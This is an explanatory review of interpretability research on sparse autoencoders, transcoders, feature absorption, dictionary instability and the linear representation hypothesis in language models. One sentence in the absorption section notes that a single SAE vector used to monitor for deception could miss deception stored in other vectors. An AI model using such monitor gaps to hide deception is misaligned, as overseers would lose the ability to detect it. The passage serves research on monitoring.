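*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) randomized parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. In one version, each dictionary vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE, and matched or beat the normal SAE on RAVEL.

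This version is less random than it sounds, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction that training favors. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so training can still put a lot of useful information into the dictionary.

Fixing the dictionary completely is a stricter test, and the result depends on the metric. In sparse probing, the fixed random dictionary and a normal SAE both scored 0.70 at one sparsity level. On RAVEL, the fixed dictionary scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with about 0.72 to 0.74 for the normal SAE. In another type of SAE, fixing the dictionary lowered explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58. RAVEL and explained variance can therefore distinguish a learned dictionary from a random one, but sparse probing may not.

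An SAE can explain most of the variance in activations and still miss most of the vectors they were built from. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known vectors, some of which were active far more often than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true vectors. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

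### Could the benchmarks detect an advantage?

The benchmarks can detect large differences, but many of the gaps between neurons and dictionaries are small. Chanin ran each metric five times on the same SAE to measure how much its scores vary. Two scores must differ by 0.016 for automated interpretability, or by 0.012 for sparse probing with five units, before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

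In automated interpretability, the SAE's lead of 0.072 over all neurons is real by these thresholds, but its lead of 0.010 over the top ten neurons could be noise. Its lead of 0.019 in sparse probing is just large enough to count as real. The thresholds are only a rough guide, because they come from an SAE on the residual stream and don't account for differences between training runs.

With 500 units deleted, SCR and TPP scores both fall during training, as if training made the SAE worse. On artificial data with known features, SCR was higher for worse SAEs when many units were deleted. Chanin advises against using either metric, so the SAE's fourfold lead in SCR is weak evidence that its features are better separated.

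A benchmark can also miss a large advantage of learned dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether units could detect 1,500 two-word phrases. Neurons averaged 0.988 out of 1 on the usual measure. But the text that most activated each selected unit contained the right phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder's units and almost none of the neurons. The neurons could therefore separate the test examples without representing the phrases.

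This seriously weakens the case that neurons are just as good, which relies heavily on similar sparse probing scores. Unlike the neurons, the transcoder clearly had units for specific phrases, but it's less clear that the model itself treats those phrases as units. A dictionary with enough vectors could assign one to any common phrase, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model represents such features.

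### When a dictionary is still worth training

Phrase detectors show why it helps to be able to choose the number of vectors in a dictionary. An MLP has too few neurons to give each common phrase its own, but a large dictionary can have a vector for each one. Models with more neurons may need a dictionary less. In a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, the text that most strongly activated the selected neuron contained the right phrase 20.1% of the time, far more often than in the dense models.

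A dictionary can also combine neurons into something easier to read. Shabalin and Piotrowski found three neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B that were active when the model translated the Russian word for "red". Each had several unrelated meanings. The transcoder had vectors that mixed two to four neurons and responded specifically to red. Someone reading only the neurons would have had to work out what the three had in common.

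A person also has less to read when fewer units are active. The SAE in Ye and colleagues' comparison explains 70% of the variance with about 100 vectors per token and leaves out the other 30%, whereas an MLP's own sum can need thousands of neurons per layer to keep a model's predictions nearly unchanged. For a question about one specific behavior, neurons and a good ranking method may be enough, without extra training.

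The case for dictionaries is strongest on the residual stream. Its coordinates are mostly arbitrary, and it contains the combined output of many layers, so no single MLP's columns can describe it. Alternatives to an SAE there include the J-lens, which covers only directions tied to single tokens, and classifiers trained on labeled examples, which find only concepts someone has labeled. Paulo and colleagues recommend training transcoders on the individual MLPs instead, partly because SAEs on neighboring layers of the stream learn very similar features, which wastes computing power. But a transcoder describes only what its MLP adds to the stream, so it misses what the attention layers add.

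## What does a sparse reconstruction miss or distort?

An SAE describes a residual stream activation with a short list of active vectors, but that list can be incomplete or misleading. The SAE leaves out part of each activation, and its encoder often misses the best code that its dictionary allows. Training for sparsity also favors merging concepts that occur together, and a second training run can produce a partly different dictionary. A larger dictionary leaves out less of each activation but makes some of the other problems worse.

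### Error that a larger dictionary doesn't remove

Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error levels off above zero as dictionaries grow. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the remaining error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They fitted a matrix on 150,000 activations to predict an SAE's error vector from the original activation, then tested it on 97,000 others. Across SAEs of different sizes and sparsity for two Gemma 2 models, the matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

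A feature missing from the dictionary causes an error that is linear in the activation. If an activation is (a, b, c) and the dictionary covers only the first two coordinates, the error is (0, 0, c), which a matrix can compute from the activation. If the dictionary covers all three coordinates but the encoder sets every coefficient below 1 to zero, the error in the first coordinate is 0.8 when a is 0.8 and zero when a is 1.2. No matrix can compute that error from the activation.

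For SAEs with about 60 active vectors at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the curves that Engels and colleagues fitted give these shares of unexplained variance:

| Dictionary size | Total | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| About 1 million | 21.9% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 18.6% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

So a larger dictionary reduces the linear part, as we would expect if it adds missing features, but leaves the nonlinear part unchanged. The last row assumes that the trend continues far beyond the sizes tested. The nonlinear part was also roughly constant at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, but at some other layers it fell slightly as dictionaries grew.

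The nonlinear part shrinks when the SAE is allowed to use more vectors at once, so some of it may come from weak features that the SAE drops to stay sparse, as in the example with the threshold. But Engels and colleagues suspect that much of it isn't a sum of unlearned features. When they trained a new SAE on each part of the error, the one for the nonlinear part did modestly worse. It left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. The nonlinear part still matters to the model, because leaving it out damages the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

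They also tested two remedies. Replacing the encoder with a search for better coefficients cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. They could predict only 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error from the outputs of SAEs on the preceding layers.

### Codes that the encoder can't produce

Even with a perfect dictionary, an SAE's encoder can compute the wrong coefficients. The amortization gap is the difference between the encoder's coefficients and the best possible ones. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return optimal coefficients for every activation.

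O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that one linear layer followed by ReLU can't do this when there are more features than dimensions. Suppose N features share M dimensions, with M smaller than N, and any two features can be active together. Leaving out biases, the argument has four steps:

1. When only feature A is active, with strength 1, A's score must be 1. Every other feature's score must be zero or negative, so that ReLU turns it off.
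2. When A and B are both active, A's score must still be 1. Scores add, so A's score is now 1 plus whatever A scores when only B is active. That second number must be exactly zero.
3. The same holds for every pair. A table of scores, with one row for each feature active alone, therefore has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.
4. Such a table contains N independent rows. But the encoder computes every score from only M numbers, so at most M rows can be independent, which is a contradiction.

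The three features at 120 degrees in a plane are an example. ReLU recovers any one of them when it is active alone, but halves both coefficients when two are active.

The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code. An encoder could still do well on the codes that usually occur, so the gap has to be measured. O'Neill and colleagues generated artificial activations in 8 dimensions from 16 features, with three active at a time. When they supplied the true dictionary, the correlation between estimated and true coefficients was nearly 10% higher for an encoder with a hidden layer than for a standard SAE. Searching for the coefficients did better still. The hidden layer's advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

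O'Neill and colleagues then trained dictionaries of 16,896 vectors on GPT-2 small. An encoder with a hidden layer had a lower error than the standard SAE (0.055 against 0.061) and used fewer active vectors (31 against 36). Its features also had much better descriptions, with a median score of 0.83 against about 0.6, although twice as many of its vectors were dead. O'Neill and colleagues couldn't explain why the descriptions improved so much. The result weakens the case for keeping encoders simple, but Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger encoder might extract features the model can't use, and the result doesn't settle that. The experiments didn't include TopK or JumpReLU encoders, which are now common.

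### How "starts with S" stops firing on "short"

As a dictionary grows, several specific vectors often replace one general vector, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one vector for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". This kind of splitting does little harm, because a person can easily identify both vectors and use them together.

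Absorption is harder to notice. At layer 3 of the same model, one SAE vector fires on most tokens that start with S, so a researcher would naturally label it "starts with S". But it doesn't fire on "short". Another vector, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

To see why training favors this, let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for the word "short". Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation for "short" is s + h, while other S words contain s without h. Two dictionaries can rebuild all of these activations:

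| | Separate vectors | Absorbed vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | s and h | s and s + h |
| Encoder rows | s and h | s − h and h |
| Coefficients on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Coefficients on another S word | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| L1 penalty on "short" | 2λ | λ |

With the absorbed dictionary, the first score on "short" is (s − h) · (s + h) = 1 − 1 = 0, so "starts with S" stays off. The reconstruction is still exact because the second column already contains s. The saving doesn't depend on letting that column grow longer, since fixing its length at 1 raises its coefficient to √2, and the penalty of 1.41λ is still below 2λ.

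Chanin and colleagues prove that partial absorption also lowers the penalty. If the second column is h + δs and the first encoder row is s − δh, for any δ between 0 and 1, the expected penalty from these two vectors is

λ × [(2 − δ) × P(short) + P(another S word)]

The reconstruction stays perfect throughout, so training has a reason to increase δ all the way to 1.

An experiment with four artificial features confirmed the mechanism. When the features were independent, an SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only together with a second, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one, so the general feature's coefficient dropped to zero when both were present. Allowing the general feature's strength to vary made the absorption partial. With both features at full strength, the general feature's coefficient was then 0.22 instead of 1.

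In Gemma, the "short" vector has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a trained classifier uses for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main vector's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. When the researchers deleted it, the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short" fell far more than when they deleted any other vector. After they removed the S direction from the vector, deleting the vector had no significant effect. The "short" vector therefore contained the first-letter information, although its label did not indicate this.

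Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. Someone who used a single vector to monitor for deception could therefore miss kinds of deception that have their own vectors. The researchers suggest remedies such as sparse coding with an explicit hierarchy, but didn't test any.

### Larger dictionaries can combine concepts

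The same saving can lead an SAE to combine independent concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary of six vectors can describe a blue square with two active vectors, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine, with one vector for each combination, needs only "blue square". The larger dictionary gives a sparser description, although the network represents color and shape separately.

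Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes by moving vectors from a larger one into a smaller one. Some vectors improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had been missing something. For example, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 vectors had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no close match in an SAE with 768. Other vectors made the reconstruction worse because they repeated what the smaller SAE already covered. Some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's vectors, as a vector for "blue square" would resemble separate vectors for "blue" and "square".

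They then trained a second SAE on the columns of the first, to see whether those columns were sums of simpler parts. The vector for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a vector's parts, a language model picked the right vector from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

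The second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the columns, so its parts are far from a complete account. It is also designed to favor sparse sums, so we can't assume that its parts are the network's real units. Still, the experiment shows that a vector with a clear label may be divisible. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

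### A different seed gives a different dictionary

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the seed and paired up their vectors. They counted a pair as shared if the two encoder rows had a cosine of at least 0.7 and the two decoder columns did too. Two SAEs with 32,768 vectors on an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their vectors. Two with 131,000 vectors on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

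The share of unmatched vectors fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of an average SAE's vectors still had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. So a second run may not find the same vector, even if its meaning is clear, and any single run probably misses some interpretable vectors.

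In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream. About 52% of the vectors reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. This looks better than Paulo and Belrose's result, but the studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder columns.

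The rarely repeated vectors mattered less for both reconstruction and the model's predictions. Deleting them did less damage than deleting a quarter as many of the most repeatable vectors, a ratio that roughly equalized how often the two groups fired. Descriptions of the rarely repeated vectors more often mentioned surface patterns such as word fragments.

As a group, however, these vectors spanned nearly the same subspace in each run. This can happen when many features lie in a space with few dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 80 features in general position and 20 that lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a vector for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The vectors for those 20 differed between runs but spanned the same plane. In such cases, the subspace is a more reliable unit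 than any single vector in it.

Longer training doesn't solve the problem. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the vectors still almost never reappeared. The type of SAE matters more:

| SAE type | Active vectors | Explained variance | Reappear in at least 95% of runs | Reappear in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
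| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most repeatable type also has the worst reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues largely avoided this trade-off by pooling vectors from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the most repeatable ones and briefly retraining. The resulting SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. Their method requires training several SAEs, and they didn't show that a single run could do as well.

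Stability across training runs is useful, and unlike many description scores, it clearly separates a trained GPT-2 from a random one. But stable vectors can still be wrong, because absorption comes from the training objective, and every run may absorb "starts with S" into "short" in the same way.

### When sparse coding would find the true vectors

Under some conditions, sparse coding provably recovers the vectors that generated the data, up to their order and scale. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues build an optimistic account of neural networks on such results in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025). The proofs assume that the data are sparse sums of fixed vectors. They usually also need one condition on the dictionary and another on the coefficients, as *Position* (2025) explains.

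If no code uses more than m dictionary vectors, and any 2m vectors in the dictionary are linearly independent, then each activation has only one code. If two different codes gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most 2m vectors equal to zero, which independence rules out. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that checking the independence condition is computationally intractable in general, so researchers use substitutes.

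One substitute uses μ, the largest overlap between any two vectors of length 1. Codes with m active vectors are unique if

(2m − 1)μ < 1

For 10,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, μ is about 0.2, so the test guarantees uniqueness for at most two active vectors, while SAEs often use dozens. The test is pessimistic because it assumes the worst overlaps all occur together, and random directions usually allow many more active vectors. But concept vectors aren't random, and those for "violin" and "cello" probably overlap far more than 0.2, which makes it harder to tell from an activation which of them is present.

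Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use a less demanding test, which requires a weighted sum of dictionary vectors to have roughly the same length as its list of coefficients, but only for combinations that arise from the codes in the data. They report that the dictionaries learned in practice pass an approximate version of this test. They also prove that without such a condition, two encoders can share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well but still activate different vectors, so a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. To address these problems, they modified TopK SAEs, and the modified versions had lower error and were more stable across runs than standard ones. One change allows negative coefficients, so that a concept and its opposite don't need separate vectors.

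The condition on the coefficients is that features must occur in sufficiently varied combinations. In the version that Nelson and colleagues use, every vector must have some chance of being the only one that two randomly chosen activations share. Language breaks this rule whenever one concept implies another. For example, any two activations that contain "short" also share "starts with S", so the rule fails in the case where absorption occurs. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also requires a limit on the number of features in each data point and at least as many data points as features. There is usually enough text, but a feature may be so rare that it almost never appears in the training sample.

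These results also assume that the method finds the right solution. The ReLU encoder can miss the best code, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE's loss. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves recovery for an SAE, but only when two features are almost never active at once and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. At most 2n directions in n dimensions can meet the second condition, so a stream with 768 dimensions could hold at most 1,536 such features, far fewer than in the dictionaries that researchers train. Related concepts would also need directions at least 90 degrees apart. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) instead studies what the best dictionary looks like when the data don't follow a sparse model.

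Good reconstruction with few active vectors therefore doesn't show that the vectors are the network's own units. In the "short" example, the absorbed dictionary rebuilds every activation exactly with fewer active vectors than the true dictionary needs, so these measures would favor it. Chanin and colleagues found what the real "short" vector contained only by removing one direction from it and checking whether the model's answer still depended on the rest.

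## Do concept vectors add and scale as the sum assumes?

A linear layer computes its output by scaling its columns and adding them, but only experiments can show whether the columns' meanings add and scale too. If adding a vector for formal writing to a vector for complaints gives a formal complaint, and doubling the complaint vector gives a stronger complaint, we can interpret a sum term by term. In language models, meanings often add and scale approximately in this way. But some concepts need more than one direction, and changing the length of a vector that steers a model toward one task can make it steer the model toward a different task.

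### Composition as addition, intensity as scaling

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions that can be added together and scaled. Olah (2024), in *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?*, reduced it to two tenets:

- **Composition as addition.** A network represents the presence of a feature by adding that feature's vector. Feedback in an informal style, for example, is the sum of a vector for feedback and a vector for informal style.
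- **Intensity as scaling.** The vector's length represents how strong the feature is, or how confident the model is that it's present. If a text probably refers to Monday but is ambiguous, the Monday vector should be shorter.

Features can add and scale without each being a single direction. Olah considers these two properties much more important than one-dimensionality. Most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but if features didn't add and scale, researchers would have to reconsider questions as basic as how to think about weights.

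Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes the weak hypothesis that networks represent some concepts as directions from the strong hypothesis that they represent all concepts this way. Finding many such directions supports the weak hypothesis but gives little evidence about the strong one, especially when the search methods can only find directions. A chess program could move knights legally without having a vector for the rule, because many circuits could jointly produce legal moves. Even a network that did look up the rule would need some mechanism to apply it, so vectors can't store everything it has learned. In a later review of the essay, Smith thought a better title would have said that the strong hypothesis *is* wrong.

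Plain addition also loses information about structure. The vectors for "red", "square", "blue" and "circle" have the same sum whether the square is red or blue. To distinguish these cases, a network must record the pairing in some other way, perhaps with a separate vector for "red square". *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) analyzes how networks might represent structured data and how this could affect the search for interpretable features.

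### Evidence for linearity

The best-known early evidence came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Later researchers trained linear probes, which read a property from an activation with a dot product. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) lists examples of such properties, including the positions of pieces on an Othello board, the truth of a statement and the latitude of a place.

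Steering provides causal evidence. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved a small Qwen model's math performance by editing its MLP down-projections, without any training. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu et al., 2026) showed that the edit is equivalent to pushing activations along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends linearly on the current activations. Astra had built the direction from short texts with and without repetition, because the small model tended to get stuck in loops. Such an edit adds a multiple of the same vector to each column of the down-projection.

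Not every behavior has such a direction. Researchers often make a steering vector by averaging the differences within pairs of activations, one with the behavior and one without. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when these differences point the same way.

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, tested additivity more directly by using an SAE's coefficients to predict and correct its reconstruction error. The prediction used both the coefficients and their pairwise products, which would capture concepts that combine non-additively. The products accounted for only 4.5% of the correction. Claflin also found a unit with a non-additive effect on formal and emotional vocabulary (p = 0.027), but had selected it from 7,500 units for its sensitivity to those qualities, so this is weak evidence.

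### A circle needs two coordinates

Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. If Monday is at angle zero and each day is a seventh of a turn further on, the coordinates are:

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
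| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate. Thursday's second coordinate is between Monday's and Tuesday's, so the second coordinate doesn't follow the order of the week. With both coordinates, moving forward one day is always the same rotation.

Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the coordinates splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be roughly independent parts. Dog breeds, if each had its own direction, would be parts that never occur together. A circle doesn't split either way. Its coordinates aren't independent, for example, because a first coordinate of 0.62 leaves only two possible values for the second.

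To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts about days and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers then moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of that token's activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has a circle of days but correctly completed only 8 of the 49 day prompts, so having the circle isn't enough to do the calculation.

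A circle is compatible with both of Olah's tenets. Meaning changes with the angle around the circle, and each point can shrink toward zero as the feature weakens, which turns the circle into a cone. Engels and colleagues describe the shapes they found as cones, in which one direction represents intensity and sets the circle's radius.

### Seven points or a continuous ring?

In Mistral 7B, the representation of "very early on Monday" is shifted slightly toward Sunday, and that of "very late on Monday" slightly toward Tuesday. This suggests that positions between days have meanings too. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found little evidence for this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much.

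Steering experiments led to the same conclusion. On prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day's representation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step off the ring, in the direction that separates late times from early ones, changed it by one to two hours. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early layer's activation around the ring at constant speed, the model's behavior barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Steering close to the output changed the behavior more smoothly, which may explain why earlier work found a continuous ring.

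Two of their results support the tenets. The first comes from prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more equally likely, the activation moved toward the center of the ring. When they were equally likely, its radius was 21% to 27% smaller than when the prompt named one day with certainty, much like Olah's ambiguous Monday.

The other result comes from web text excerpts that end in a weekday. The researchers replaced the weekday with each of the other six. The preceding words mostly shifted all seven days by the same vector, which is what composition as addition predicts. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the spread within each weekday from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius.

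Results from the prompts about uncertainty fit addition less well. If the model represented an even chance of Monday or Tuesday by adding half of each vector, the activation would lie midway between the two days, but it stayed near one of them. However, the researchers measured the activation at the end of the sentence, where attention can still retrieve both names, so the model may not need to represent both days there.

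### Dictionaries made of blocks

A sparse dictionary tends to represent a circle as separate points. An SAE with the four vectors (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1) can reconstruct every day exactly, but six of the seven days need two active vectors. Tuesday's L1 penalty is (0.62 + 0.78)λ = 1.40λ. With one dictionary vector per day, each day needs only one active vector and its penalty is λ. Training for sparsity therefore favors seven separate vectors, and the list of active vectors doesn't show that the days form a circle.

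This may be acceptable for weekdays, since little that is meaningful seems to lie between them. But Gupta and colleagues leave concepts that vary continuously, such as color, for future work. On a continuous circle of radius 1, one active vector leaves an error of sin δ when the point is at an angle δ from it. A larger dictionary divides the circle into smaller pieces, which reduces the largest error from 0.43 with seven evenly spaced vectors to 0.13 with 24.

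*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tested five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, where activations for concepts such as temperature and color lie on smooth curves or surfaces with few dimensions. The SAEs spread each curve or surface over many overlapping vectors, far more than its dimensions require. For calendar years, some vectors activated every ten years and others tracked the decade.

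Bhalla and colleagues argue that this could also explain why different training runs produce different dictionaries, since one curve can be divided in many equally good ways. To find which vectors belong together, they looked at which ones tend to fire together or exclude each other. This worked better than grouping vectors that point in similar directions, the method used earlier to find the circle of days.

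Some newer dictionaries use a block of several vectors as the basic unit. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) assumes that an activation is a sum of a few concepts, each of which contributes a point on a low-dimensional surface. Its block-sparse featurizer keeps a few blocks but allows any combination of coefficients inside each one, so it can represent any day on the circle with one block. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also selects whole blocks and proves that one block can represent an entire multidimensional feature.

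In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested blocks on artificial activations built from 128 known features, half of them straight and half curved. The best-matching block recovered 77% of a feature's variance on average, compared with 36% for the best-matching SAE vector. This comparison disadvantages the SAE, because a single vector can't cover a curved feature. Grouping the SAE's vectors after training raised its score to 65%, or 59% when some features tended to occur together.

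Blocks still split some features in two, and a three-dimensional block sometimes merged two or three unrelated one-dimensional features. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting by making overlapping blocks compete, but their attempts to mix block sizes failed. In real vision models, most features were still spread over several blocks.

### Storing tokens at different magnitudes

The circle and the blocks preserve both tenets, but a small network can learn a code that violates one of them, intensity as scaling. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. These networks read one token at a time and hold all information about earlier tokens in a single state vector. The smallest networks stored the token at each position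 with a different magnitude.

Decimal numbers work similarly. We can store a 3 followed by a 7 as 3 + 0.7 = 3.7. This is an exact weighted sum with coefficients 1 and 0.1, and both digits lie along the same line. But scaling the 3 down to 0.3 gives a 3 in the second place, not a weaker 3 in the first. To read the second digit, we first have to identify the first one and subtract it, which no linear probe can do. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations because we have to peel off the layers in order.

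They tested two explanations by editing the final state to change a token, then checking whether the network repeated the edited sequence. One edit assumed that each position had its own linear subspace, and the other assumed that each position had its own magnitude.

| Size of the state vector | Accuracy assuming subspaces | Accuracy assuming magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
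| 128 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

This is a clear counterexample to the strong hypothesis, but only in small networks trained on one artificial task. The largest networks had a separate linear subspace for each position, and medium-sized networks had linear subspaces for pairs of neighboring tokens. Networks therefore seem to learn linear codes when they have enough room. A language model has a much longer state vector but also far more to store, so this experiment doesn't show which kind of code it would use.

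### One direction, four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) found that both assumptions can fail in ordinary language models. The experiments used gradient descent to learn steering vectors that made responses suited to a task more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions.

In one experiment, Hewitt learned a single direction v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steered the model toward only the first of four tasks, adding α₂v toward only the second, and so on. One task was to write responses with negative sentiment. A longer vector produced a different behavior, whereas it would have produced more of the same behavior if length corresponded to intensity.

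In the other experiment, Hewitt learned two vectors that each steered the model toward a different task. Their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task. If the vectors composed by addition, the sum should have produced both behaviors at once.

Hewitt accepts that some directions behave linearly in some contexts and objects only to relying on this. Hewitt advises researchers to expect that a network may process any intervention in a complex way, and to test the intervention's effects thoroughly.

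### Why an exact sum can have a nonlinear effect

Adding a vector to the residual stream is exact, but the layers that follow respond to the whole stream and don't treat each term separately. A few ReLU neurons are enough to reproduce both of Hewitt's effects. Suppose a later layer reads the strength t of a single direction and computes

ReLU(t − 1) − 2 ReLU(t − 2) + ReLU(t − 3)

The result is 1 when t is 2, and 0 when t is below 1 or above 3. Three neurons with columns w, −2w and w would therefore add w to the stream only when the strength is close to 2. Four such groups, each tuned to a different strength, could trigger four different tasks.

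For the sum, let a and b be the amounts of the two vectors, and let three neurons promote one task each:

- **Task 1:** ReLU(a − b)
- **Task 2:** ReLU(b − a)
- **Task 3:** ReLU(a + b − 1)

With only the first vector present, a is 1, b is 0 and only the first neuron fires. With only the second vector, only the second neuron fires. With both, the first two neurons don't fire and the third does. A real model needn't contain circuits this tidy, but it has so many neurons and dimensions that gradient descent has a lot of freedom to find vectors with this effect.

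Normalization is another nonlinear part of a transformer. It rescales the residual stream, so a vector's effect isn't proportional to its length. Suppose the stream is (0,10) and normalization divides it by its length. Adding (5,0) before normalization gives (0.45,0.89), while adding (20,0) gives (0.89,0.45). Making the added vector four times as long only doubles its component in the result, and halves the component that was already there.

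Large steering vectors can also push activations outside their usual range and degrade the model's output. Some newer methods avoid this by rotating the activation toward the concept vector while keeping its length fixed. They steer better on several benchmarks, but *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* questions whether the length has to stay exactly the same.

A gated neuron multiplies its two scores, so it can respond to a combination of vectors. If one vector gives a gate score of 2 and an in score of 0, and another gives a gate score of 0 and an in score of 3, the neuron fires only when both are present.

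Attention is nonlinear because it exponentiates its scores. Two tokens with equal scores each get half the attention. Raising one score by 2 increases that token's share to 88%, but raising the score by another 2 increases the share only to 98%.

The tenets concern how the stream represents concepts, so a nonlinear response doesn't by itself contradict them. The stream can contain "Michael" plus "Jordan", and it is useful for a neuron to promote "basketball" only when both are present. Hewitt's results still matter because researchers often decide what a vector means by adding it and observing what the model does. Judged this way, one direction can have four meanings, and the sum of two vectors can have a meaning that neither vector has alone.

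### Are optimized vectors unnatural?

One objection is that gradient descent may find vectors that no text would ever produce, and that these would reveal nothing about the concepts the model uses. A vector from an SAE, or from the average difference between two sets of activations, might be more natural. Hewitt argues that averages of activations in a high-dimensional space are odd too, and that optimized vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt invites critics to define "natural" precisely enough to exclude these counterexamples, and grants that such a definition may exist.

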